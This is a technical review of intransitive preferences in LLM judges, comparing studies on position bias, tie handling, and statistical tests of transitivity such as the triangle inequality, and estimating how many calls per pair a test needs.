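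Averaging over the two orders may explain much of the increase that came with reasoning. A judge that reasons first is usually almost certain of its verdict. Suppose it gives response a a 99.9% chance in one order and 0.2% in the other. The average is 0.5005, which counts as a tie with the band and as a win for a without it. Response a wins only because 0.2% is slightly further from 0 than 99.9% is from 100%, a difference that probably means very little. If all three pairs are like this, the winners are close to coin tosses, and they form a strict cycle about a quarter of the time.

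Position bias doesn't explain the transitivity violations on instructions where the order of the responses never changed a winner. There was 1 violation among the 301 such instructions with plain reasoning, and 5 among 268 when the judge also had a checklist. These violations are where one would look for a real cycle, but there are too few to support much of a conclusion.

Allowing ties made the judge more sensitive to order again. Without the band, it also raised the count of violations from 47 to 92 without the checklist and from 52 to 139 with the checklist. If a declared tie enters the average as 0.5, some of these are tie-type violations rather than strict cycles. With the band, allowing ties slightly lowered the count without the checklist and slightly raised it with the checklist.

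### Six judges and no strict cycles

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) separate the types of violation. They tested six small judges from the GPT-5.4, Ministral 3 and Gemma 3 families on 200 texts from each of two human-rated collections. For CLEAR, teachers judged which of two school texts was easier for students to understand. ASAP 2.0 contains student essays graded from 1 to 6. Each judge compared the texts in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if its winner changed.

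None of the six judges produced a strict cycle on either collection. All the violations involved ties:

| Judge | CLEAR, winner changes | CLEAR, tie-type violations | ASAP, winner changes | ASAP, tie-type violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 22% | 10.7% | 21% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 9.9% | 27% | 13.8% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 21% | 6.6% | 22% | 7.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 16% | 4.9% | 17% | 3.6% |
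| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 27.2% | 66% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24% | 7.8% | 16% | 5.8% |

Brocai and Becker report a correlation of 0.928 between the rate of intransitivity and the rate at which verdicts changed with order. They conclude that intransitivity largely reflects the same indecision on close pairs that makes verdicts change with order.

Part of this correlation comes from their coding, which turns every order-sensitive pair into a tie. Every violation in the data contains a tie, so a judge with no order-sensitive pairs would have had no violations. The correlation also depends heavily on Gemma-3-4B. Without that judge, it falls to about 0.66 when recomputed from the published figures. GPT-5.4-nano and Ministral-3-3B changed their verdicts on almost the same share of essay pairs, but GPT-5.4-nano's violation rate was twice as high.

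The absence of strict cycles is also less conclusive than it looks. The published percentages are consistent with samples of 243 triads on CLEAR and 225 on ASAP, and finding no cycles in 243 triads is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. A strict cycle also requires the judge to pick the same winner in both orders on all three pairs. Gemma-3-4B picked the same winner in both orders on only 22% of CLEAR pairs, so perhaps two or three of its triads could have formed a strict cycle.

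Still, we can estimate from these figures what a study that judged each pair only once would have found. With one call per pair in a random order, a triad with two or three ties becomes a strict cycle a quarter of the time, and a triad with two wins in a row and a tie does so half the time. If the verdicts are stable when repeated, Gemma-3-4B would have produced strict cycles on about 20% of the CLEAR triads and at least 16% of the ASAP triads. For the other five judges, the lower bound on the expected rate ranges from 0.9% to 5.1%, depending on the judge and the collection. Presentation order would have caused all of these cycles, since none remained when the judges read both orders.

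The direction of the changed verdicts also supports the theory. A constant push towards one slot can produce two ties and a win, but not two wins in a row and a tie. Triads with two wins in a row and a tie made up at most 0.9% of the total in 11 of the 12 tests, and 4.9% in the other, GPT-5.4-nano on the essays. GPT-5.4-nano's changed verdicts there went in both directions, with 21% favouring the first slot, whereas most other judges' changes went almost entirely one way. Its output also varies between identical calls, so noise may have contributed.

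The direction of the position bias often depended on the task. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first slot in 97% of its changed verdicts on the school texts but in only 3% on the essays. The bias of both Ministral judges reversed almost as completely.

### The tie rule in TrustJudge

Wang and colleagues, in *TrustJudge*, combined the two orders in different ways, so their results show how much the rule for conflicts matters. Their baseline is the one Brocai and Becker use, in which a conflict becomes a tie. Their alternative adds up the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss over both orders and picks the most likely outcome. The table shows the share of groups of four responses with at least one violation of any kind:

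| Judge | Conflicts become ties | Probabilities added | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 76% |

The judge reads both orders under either rule, so about three quarters of the violations depend on how the evaluator resolves conflicts between the two orders. Some of these conflicts were probably noise, because the judges ran at temperature 1, and adding probabilities also reduces that noise.

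Another of their methods lowers the violation rate without correcting for position. It computes how probable the text is under the model in each order and keeps only the verdict from the more probable order. GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations fell from 14.0% to 4.8% of groups of four. The method removes most ties, which is enough to remove most tie-type violations. A lower rate therefore doesn't show that a judge has become less biased.

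Brocai and Becker cite *TrustJudge* for the finding that ties drive 85% to 90% of violations. If this refers to two ties and a win, the type that Wang and colleagues associate with ties, the share is higher than the 63% expected under the baseline rule from a judge that tosses a coin on every call. The rest of that judge's violations would be two wins in a row and a tie (32%) or strict cycles (5%). If a judge had consistent scores and a constant bias towards one slot, all of its violations would be two ties and a win. On that reading, the reported share is closer to what position bias would produce than to what random verdicts would.

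Wang and colleagues also found more violations in a judge trained for reasoning. When conflicting verdicts were counted as ties, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had violations in 44.6% of groups of four, compared with 20.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that training on mathematics damaged the DeepSeek model's ability to judge. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning itself may also contribute, by making the verdicts more extreme.

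A rate of 7.2% for groups of four means that between 1.8% and 7.2% of triads violate transitivity. Wang and colleagues report rates for triads in a separate test, in which three judges assessed factuality, coherence and helpfulness one at a time. In that test, 17.4% to 19.6% of triads violated transitivity under the baseline rule, and 5.5% to 8.2% did when the probabilities were added.

### Cycles when ties are impossible

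Studies do find strict cycles when the judge must choose a winner and sees each pair in only one order. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested four judges on news summaries from SummEval. For each of 30 articles, a judge compared eight summaries in pairs on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. It answered "A" or "B" three times per pair, and the researchers don't mention swapping the order.

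Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triads formed a strict cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. However, 33% to 50% of the articles had at least one cycle when the judges compared coherence, and the figure reached 67% for one judge on fluency. Gupta and Kumar argue that inconsistency is widespread despite the low overall rate.

A small share of cyclic triads can put a cycle in a much larger share of articles, because each article's eight summaries form 56 triads. Llama-3.1-70B produced cycles on 0.8% of triads. If these occurred independently, 36% of articles would contain at least one, and 33% did. Mistral-Small produced cycles on 4.1% of triads. If these occurred independently, 90% of articles would contain at least one, but only 50% did. Its cycles are therefore concentrated in fewer articles than chance predicts.

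Cycles are concentrated partly because a single reversed verdict can create several of them. If a judge ranks eight summaries consistently except for one reversed verdict, the number of cycles equals the number of summaries ranked between the two being compared. Reversing the verdict between the top and bottom summaries creates six cycles, while reversing one between neighbours creates none.

In the worst case, Mistral-Small produced 17 cycles on one article, or 30.4% of its triads. Random verdicts would average 14 cycles, and the maximum for eight items is 20.

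We can't tell how many of these cycles came from position bias. If the order of each pair was random, position bias alone could have produced this many. With evenly spread scores, a judge with a constant bias toward one position would reach a cycle rate of 4.1% if swapping the order changed its choice on roughly 30% of pairs. In *BayesJudge*, swapping the order changed the choice of GPT-4o-mini, one of the four judges, on 30% of SummEval pairs, although the prompt there was different and allowed ties. But if the lower-numbered system always came first, a very strong bias would have hidden cycles, while a weaker one could still have created some. Repeating a prompt three times in one order reduces noise but leaves position bias unchanged.

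In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel and colleagues randomised the order of the options. The three judges in their housing and emergency tests, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, could not declare ties, so any position bias would have directly affected the cycle rate.

One of the three judges was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In SAGE, the test suite introduced in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 76.2% of this model's verdicts did not reverse when the answers were swapped. If it were that sensitive to order when comparing households, position bias alone could produce a cycle rate close to that of coin flips. But it had the fewest cycles of the three judges on all four data sets, so it is probably less sensitive to order on this task than in SAGE.

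Pokharel and colleagues found that the cycle rate stayed roughly constant as they added more cases. In their Bradley-Terry simulation, it fell in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of cases. They conclude that the judges' errors, unlike errors in the Bradley-Terry model, don't depend on how far apart two cases are.

That conclusion doesn't follow from this comparison. The comparison varies the number of cases by taking random subsets of the same data, and the expected cycle rate in a random subset equals the rate in the full set, whatever causes the errors. The expected rate would also stay constant for a judge that followed the Bradley-Terry model. The simulation behaves differently because each added item extends the scale, so most pairs become very far apart and easy to judge.

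### The effect on rankings

Violations on individual prompts may not matter to someone who only wants to rank models. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all 805 instructions, they found no cycle among any three of the 20 models. They found one when they replaced each average with a single call in a random order. In that cycle, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

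This cycle arose by chance. The researchers drew each single call at random from the four they had already recorded, so the expected win rates were the same as before. The draws only added noise, which was enough to reverse a nearly even comparison.

A milder inconsistency remained in the averaged results. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers beat GPT-4o's 50% of the time, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. If a single score per model explained these results, GPT-4-Turbo's answers would also beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but they actually won 72%.

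Such a gap can appear even if every judgment is consistent. Suppose three models A, B and C have scores of 2, 0 and −1 on half the instructions and 0, 2 and 1 on the other half. A and B are even overall, but B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C only 61%. The scores rank the models consistently on every instruction. The mismatch arises because the score differences between models vary from one instruction to another.

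The choice of baseline model also affected the rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever of the 20 served as the baseline. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores. With a correction for answer length, this raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking from human votes, from 82.1% to 86.3%. The number of model pairs ordered differently from the human ranking fell from 17 to 13, out of 190. But comparing all pairs takes about ten times as many judgments as using one baseline, so the gain may come from the extra data rather than better handling of cycles.

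Gupta and Kumar tried to improve their rankings by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle. On coherence, this changed agreement with the human ranking of the eight summarisation systems by at most one pair out of 28, compared with counting wins. Agreement rose for one judge, fell for another and did not change for the other two.

Brocai and Becker offer a reason why many violations do so little harm. In a Bradley-Terry model, let Δ be the difference between two texts' scores. The log-probability of the expected verdict exceeds that of the opposite verdict by:

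log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ

Reversing a verdict therefore changes the fit by 0.2 for a close pair with Δ = 0.2 and by 3 for a distant pair with Δ = 3. Errors are more common on close pairs, but each error on a distant pair harms the ranking more. Brocai and Becker checked this with simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts 60% of the time. Judges with more of their errors on distant pairs produced worse rankings.

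The real judges showed a similar pattern. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, the agreement between a judge's ranking and the human ranking correlated at 0.90 with the judge's consistency on distant pairs, but at only 0.25 with its consistency on close pairs. Gemma-3-4B changed its winner on 78% of the CLEAR pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 22%, yet their rankings had similar correlations with the teachers' ranking, 0.68 and 0.69 respectively.

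The paper goes too far in dismissing intransitivity as a sign of a poor judge. Intransitivity's correlation with ranking accuracy was −0.61, which is substantial and in the expected direction. It was not significant after correction for testing five measures (p = 0.17), but the uncorrected p-value would have been about 0.04. With 12 data points from six judges, the result is uncertain, but it doesn't show that the relationship is weak.

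The argument also assumes that errors on close pairs average out. This is reasonable when each text is compared many times and the judge reads each pair in both orders. It fails if a new model always comes first, or if long texts gain more than short ones from coming first, because the errors then push a score in the same direction each time. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more on leaderboards where the top models are nearly equal. During training, a single verdict can determine a reward, so there may be no ranking to average over.

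### The studies side by side

The rates below are comparable only between studies that treat order and ties the same way. For Xu and colleagues, the strict-cycles column gives the rates without the tie band, and the last column gives the minimum share of instructions with a violation that involves a tie.

| Study | Order treatment | Tie rule | Strict cycles | Tie-type violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
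| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | both orders, probabilities averaged | average from 0.475 to 0.525 | 0.2–2.9% of instructions | at least 3.0–5.6% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | both orders, probabilities averaged | average from 0.475 to 0.525 | 0.2–2.0% of instructions | at least 18.9–22.2% |
| Brocai and Becker | both orders | conflict between orders | 0.0% of triads | 3.6–29.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, baseline | both orders | declared tie or conflict between orders | counted together with tie-type violations | 17.4–19.6% of triads for all types |
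| Wang and colleagues, probabilities added | both orders | tie is the most likely outcome | counted together with tie-type violations | 5.5–8.2% of triads for all types |
| Gupta and Kumar | no swap described | ties not allowed | 0.8–4.1% of triads | impossible |
| Pokharel and colleagues | random order for each pair | ties not allowed | found for all three judges | impossible |

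## Testing whether a remaining cycle is a real preference

Even after averaging both orders, Xu, Ruis and colleagues found strict cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three closely matched models on 23 of 805 instructions. Such a cycle could be noise, a side effect of the prompt, or something the judge really prefers. An evaluator can narrow this down in four steps:

1. Run every pair many times, with each response first in half of the calls and each label on each response equally often.
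2. Estimate the choice probabilities and their standard errors, and compute the preference part d for each pair.
3. Fit a transitive model with an order term, simulate the whole experiment from it many times, and see how often the simulations contain as many cycles as the real data.
4. Collect a second sample with new wordings of the prompt, and keep only the cycles that recur in the same direction.

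Step 3 can use a Bradley-Terry model with an order term. If fewer than 5% of the simulations reach the observed cycle rate, consistent scores, a constant position bias and sampling noise together probably don't explain that rate. Some judges' order effects vary from pair to pair, however, so a safer model gives each pair its own order term and requires only the preference terms to come from scores. The evaluator can fit this model because step 1 covers both orders.

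Step 4 is needed because a search through many triads will find some cycles by chance. If eight responses are equally good, noise alone produces about 14 cycles among their 56 triads. Each has a one in eight chance of recurring in the same direction in a second sample, so on average fewer than two recur. However, a cycle caused by a quirk of the prompt will recur in any sample that uses the same prompt, so the second sample has to change the wording.

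The first pass can use a random subset of pairs if the aim is only to estimate the cycle rate. Pokharel and colleagues show that this estimate is unbiased. They sampled 40% of the pairs, so only about 6% of triads had all three of their pairs included, but with 500 patients to rank that is still over a million triads.

### How many calls a pair needs

The standard error of a win rate p, estimated from n independent calls, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With an estimated win rate of 0.55 from 20 calls, it is √(0.55 × 0.45/20) = 0.11, more than twice the estimate's distance from 0.5. About 400 calls would reduce the standard error to 0.025, which puts 0.55 two standard errors from 0.5.

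Even 400 calls per pair aren't enough. If the true win rate is 0.55, the estimate will be more than two standard errors above 0.5 only about half the time. For a cycle in which each response beats the next 55% of the time, all three pairs would pass that threshold in only about one attempt in eight. With 800 calls per pair, or 2,400 for the triad, all three would pass about half the time.

Noise also creates cycles when the evaluator makes too few calls. For the judge with consistent scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 and no position bias, single verdicts form a strict cycle 24% of the time. Taking the majority of 20 calls per pair only lowers the rate to 17%, but with 400 calls per pair it falls to about one in 2,000.

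Stronger cycles are much easier to confirm. If each response beats the next one in two thirds of comparisons, as in the Condorcet paradox, 32 calls per pair put the win rate two standard errors above 0.5.

These figures assume that the verdicts vary independently. A judge at temperature 0 may give the same verdict 400 times, which is no more informative than one call. If the judge's verdict is a single token and the software exposes its probability, one call in each order gives the choice probabilities without sampling error. The remaining uncertainty is about the prompt's wording, so extra calls are more useful for testing new prompts.

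### Tests of transitivity from psychology

People also give different answers to the same question on different occasions, so psychologists face the same problem. In 1969, Amos Tversky offered participants pairs from a series of gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Some people chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because the chances looked nearly equal, but chose the better chance when comparing the two extreme gambles, which completed a cycle.

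Tversky tested for **weak stochastic transitivity**:

if P(a over b) ≥ 1/2 and P(b over c) ≥ 1/2, then P(a over c) ≥ 1/2

A strict cycle in the majority verdicts violates this condition. But a violation doesn't prove that anyone ever held cyclic preferences. A single person can reproduce the Condorcet paradox by switching at random between three moods, each with its own consistent ranking: a-b-c, b-c-a or c-a-b.

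Michel Regenwetter and colleagues therefore argued in 2011 for a test that allows such mixtures. Any mixture of transitive orderings satisfies the **triangle inequality**:

P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1

Since P(a over c) = 1 − P(c over a), this is the same as:

P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2

This is because a single ordering can make at most two of these three statements true, so the average number of true statements over any set of orderings can't exceed two. The person with three moods is exactly at the limit. If each response beats the next 70% of the time, the three probabilities sum to 2.1, which no mixture of transitive orderings can produce. Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that much of the evidence for intransitivity was consistent with such mixtures. With six or more options, a complete test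 needs further inequalities.

The **cyclic part** of a triad is a third measure, which uses the strength of each preference:

c = [d(a,b) + d(b,c) + d(c,a)] / 3

This is the cyclic remainder c for a set of three responses, so it is zero for any judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model. The three measures can disagree:

| P(a over b) | P(b over c) | P(a over c) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle sum (limit 1) | Cyclic part |
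|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | holds | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | holds | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | holds | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | fails | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | fails | 1.40 | 1.39 |

The second and third rows have a large cyclic part but no strict cycle. The fourth and fifth rows each have a strict cycle, but a mixture of orderings could explain only the one in the fourth row.

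Measuring the cyclic part takes fewer calls than measuring three separate win rates because it pools all three pairs. When the probabilities are near 50%, its standard error is about 1.15/√n for n calls per pair, split evenly between the orders. For a cycle of 55% preferences, c is 0.2, which is two standard errors with about 130 calls per pair, compared with 400 for separate win rates. An order part of 1.5 raises the 130 to about 220, since the log-odds of extreme probabilities are harder to estimate.

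It is also less sensitive to the text-dependent order effects that remain in d after averaging. If the gain from coming first depends only on the response in the first slot, what remains behaves like a difference of scores, so it cancels around the loop. Such a bias can distort the ranking, but only an order effect that depends on the particular combination of responses can create a cyclic part.

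Michael Birnbaum objected that tests on average probabilities can also miss real cycles. Suppose a person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a half the time, and the reverse the other half. Every choice probability is 0.5, so the data pass both tests, although this person's preferences are always cyclic. In Birnbaum's true-and-error model, participants answer each question twice in a session. The model assumes that their true preferences stay fixed within the session and that each answer has some probability e of being a mistake.

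The two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), where e is the error rate, so e can be estimated from how often they disagree. If e = 0.1, a person with a consistent ranking of three options will show some cycle 9% of the time, but the same cycle in both rounds only 0.7% of the time. A person with truly cyclic preferences would show their cycle in both rounds 53% of the time.

This is hard to apply to a language model. Separate calls share no memory, so the judge has no session in which its criterion stays fixed. An evaluator could request all the comparisons twice in one conversation, but the judge would see its earlier verdicts and might just repeat them. With separate calls, only the average probabilities are informative.

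### Cycles before and after balancing the order

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the first two tests to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models read two short scenarios and chose the morally worse one. The scenarios came in six sets of seven, and each violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the first token, so their results contain almost no sampling noise.

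They presented every pair in both orders but tested each order separately, which gave 60 sets of probabilities. Of these, 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and 13 were consistent with a mixture of orderings. Combining these totals with the number of results that changed with the order gives:

| Test | Passed in both orders | Passed in one order | Failed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 14 | 8 | 8 |
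| Mixture of orderings | 4 | 5 | 21 |

Position bias could explain many of these failures, because each test used only one order. Suppose a judge ranks C above B above A, with neighbors 1.5 apart in log-odds, and adds a bonus of 3 to the log-odds of whichever item is listed first. If the evaluator always lists pairs alphabetically, the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.818, B to C with probability 0.818, and A to C with probability 0.5. The triangle sum is 1.14, so the judge fails the mixture test even though its underlying ranking is consistent. Averaging the probabilities from both orders lowers the sum to 0.58. With a bonus of 2, the alphabetical listing would produce a strict cycle.

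A set that fails in both orders may still be failing because of position bias. Each set contains 35 triads, and the bias can make different triads fail in each order.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over both orders and all six sets, four of the five models passed both tests and had very similar rankings. They call this an "aggregation artifact" because for three of these models the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. This is a fair warning about averaging different scenarios, but averaging the two orders also removes much of the position bias, so part of the improvement may be a legitimate correction. Averaging the orders within each set would separate the two effects, and this can be done with the published probabilities.

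Llama 4 was the exception, with 11 of its 35 triads still violating weak stochastic transitivity after all the averaging, compared with about 9 expected from coin tosses. A constant position bias is unlikely to explain this. But the study used only one wording, so we don't know whether the same cycles would appear under another.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) corrected for order before testing transitivity. The 12 models it tested chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. For each pair, it computed d from the log-odds in the two orders. The first option was always labeled A, so this removed label bias along with position bias.

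The test used only triads in which the first two comparisons formed a chain, such as a over b and b over c, and measured how often the third agreed (a over c). A judge choosing at random would score 50%. Eleven of the 12 models scored between 95.7% and 100%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 85.7%.

These models had strong position bias. When both options were the same portfolio, Qwen3-8B gave one of the two labels an average probability of 99.3%, but after correction, 95.7% of its chains were transitive. A judge can therefore be very sensitive to order and still have a highly consistent preference part.

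The remaining 4.3% are strict cycles that survived order correction, at least under the main wording. Sampling noise can't be the cause, because Buchanan and Foster read Qwen3-8B's log-odds directly from the model. Some cycles may involve nearly equal portfolios, where a very small cyclic part is enough to reverse a preference. Claude's lower score is harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't expose the probabilities, so Buchanan and Foster called the model 25 times per prompt, which gives a standard error of about 0.10 for a close pair in one order. Noise could account for some of Claude's violations, although GPT-4o had the same number of calls and scored 100%.

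Portfolios may be an unusually easy case, since two numbers describe each option completely. Responses to a prompt differ in many more ways, so a judge has more chances to change criteria between comparisons.

### One ordering or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues that a model's cycles come from a mixture of consistent orderings. The study tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair several times in each order under each of four prompt wordings.

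Their main test is stricter than the ones above. Under **strong stochastic transitivity**, if a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a's win rate against c must be at least as high as the higher of the other two. The researchers measured the average shortfall from this requirement over all triads and compared it with 1,000 simulated data sets. The simulations assumed that each win probability depends only on the gap between two items' average win rates, but did not assume a specific formula for that relationship. The average shortfall was significantly larger in the real data for nearly every combination of model and task.

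One of their examples is a strict cycle in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

However, most violations of strong stochastic transitivity need not be cycles. When Singh and Davidov add a cycle of strength β to a ranking with steps of size α, strong stochastic transitivity fails once β exceeds α/2, while a strict cycle requires a β of 2α. Between those values, the judge has one clear ranking and still fails the test. Chawla and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against the Bradley-Terry model and similar models with independent noise, but not against a single ranking.

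A constant position bias can't explain their main result, because they balanced the two orders. With a constant bias, the win probability averaged over both orders still rises steadily with the score gap, as their simulations assume. But an order effect that differs between pairs could explain some of the result. Suppose a judge's scores for three items are 2, 1 and 0, with no order effect on the neighbouring pairs and an order effect of 4 between the top and bottom items. The averaged win probabilities are then 0.73 for each neighbouring pair and 0.56 for the top item against the bottom one. Strong stochastic transitivity fails because 0.56 is less than 0.73, even though the underlying scores rank the items consistently.

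They also repeated the test within each wording and each order, and the excess violations remained, which is useful evidence that mixing the wordings didn't cause them. Testing within a fixed order controls for order less well than balancing does, because it brings the constant bias back. The repeated test also checks whether the average excess persists, not whether the same triads violate transitivity each time.

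Labels may be a bigger problem than order in this study. The published algorithm randomly assigns a letter to each item in a pair and keeps those letters for every wording and order. If a model favours one of the letters, the same item gains in every call. Swapping the order doesn't cancel this, because the letter moves with the item. A label bonus of 0.5 in log-odds could turn the scores 0.4, 0.2 and 0 into a strict cycle, just as a position bonus of 0.5 can when each pair is judged only once. Chawla and colleagues note that the test could be repeated with fixed labels, but they focused on wording and order. Drawing new letters for every call would be a simple improvement.

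To look for several orderings, they fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models:

P(i over j) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)]

Here π_k is the share of choices that follow ordering k, θ_ik is item i's score in that ordering, and α_k is the share of choices in it that are coin tosses. The mixture predicted results on held-out pairs as well as or better than a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on the half-life and runaway-car tasks.

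Better prediction supports the mixture, but it doesn't show that the model switches between orderings from call to call. The fit uses only the number of wins for each pair, with no record of which choices came from the same ordering. A model with one ordering and some pairs that are harder than its scores imply could produce the same counts. The estimated number of orderings is also uncertain near the maximum of five, because the method recovered five-ordering mixtures less well in simulations. This affects DeepSeek-R1 14B, which had an effective number of 4.89 on the runaway-car task.

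Violations can also occur when a single ordering fits best. This was the case for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where its excess of violations was among the largest in the study.

The two factual tasks give another reason for caution. City sizes have a correct order, so a cycle there can only be a mistake. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third out of 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". A judge of model responses could be similarly confused about whether an answer is correct, and the resulting cycle might recur in every sample without reflecting a preference worth keeping.

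### Whose preference is cyclic?

People who call a cycle real may mean that the judge applies one rule that produces cycles, that it switches between criteria, or that it accurately predicts the preferences of a group of people.

The three responses with marks for accuracy, clarity and brevity illustrate all of these. A judge that counts how many criteria each response wins always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the three probabilities add up to 3. A judge that picks one criterion at random for each call prefers each winner two thirds of the time, so the sum is 2. If three equally large groups of people each care about a different criterion, a judge that perfectly predicts the share of votes for each response also gives a sum of 2.

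A sum clearly above 2, after correction for order and labels, rules out a mixture of transitive orderings. A sum below 2 is less informative, because noise can pull the first judge's probabilities towards 50%. To check whether a judge switches between criteria, an evaluator can name one criterion at a time in the prompt. If the cycle disappears and each criterion gives a consistent ranking, the original prompt was probably too vague, and a more specific one may be all the developer needs. Neither test can show whether the people being modelled have cyclic preferences, because that requires data from those people.

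A test needs at least three responses to the same prompt, with many votes on every pair. Such data seem to be scarce for model responses, since a typical preference data set has one comparison per prompt. The cycles used to test the General Preference Model don't provide them either, because the researchers constructed those cycles by switching criteria.

Evidence from other kinds of choices is mixed. Wasson and colleagues cite studies in which people's choices, including moral ones, were consistent with transitive preferences once the analysis allowed for variation. This is evidence against cycles in an individual's preferences, but pooled votes could still form cycles.

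Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human votes on the runaway-car dilemmas and found three orderings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest mostly protects children and pregnant women, while the second protects people of high status, such as doctors and executives. So people do disagree in a structured way, as a Condorcet cycle requires. But a pooled cycle is possible here only because people don't follow their orderings perfectly. If they did, the ordering with 59% of the votes would win every majority comparison.

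Disagreement among annotators is therefore not enough to establish a cycle. About 100 votes on a triad would give a reasonable first test for a strong cycle, in which each response wins two thirds of the votes against the next. A cycle of 55% majorities would take 1,200 votes or more.
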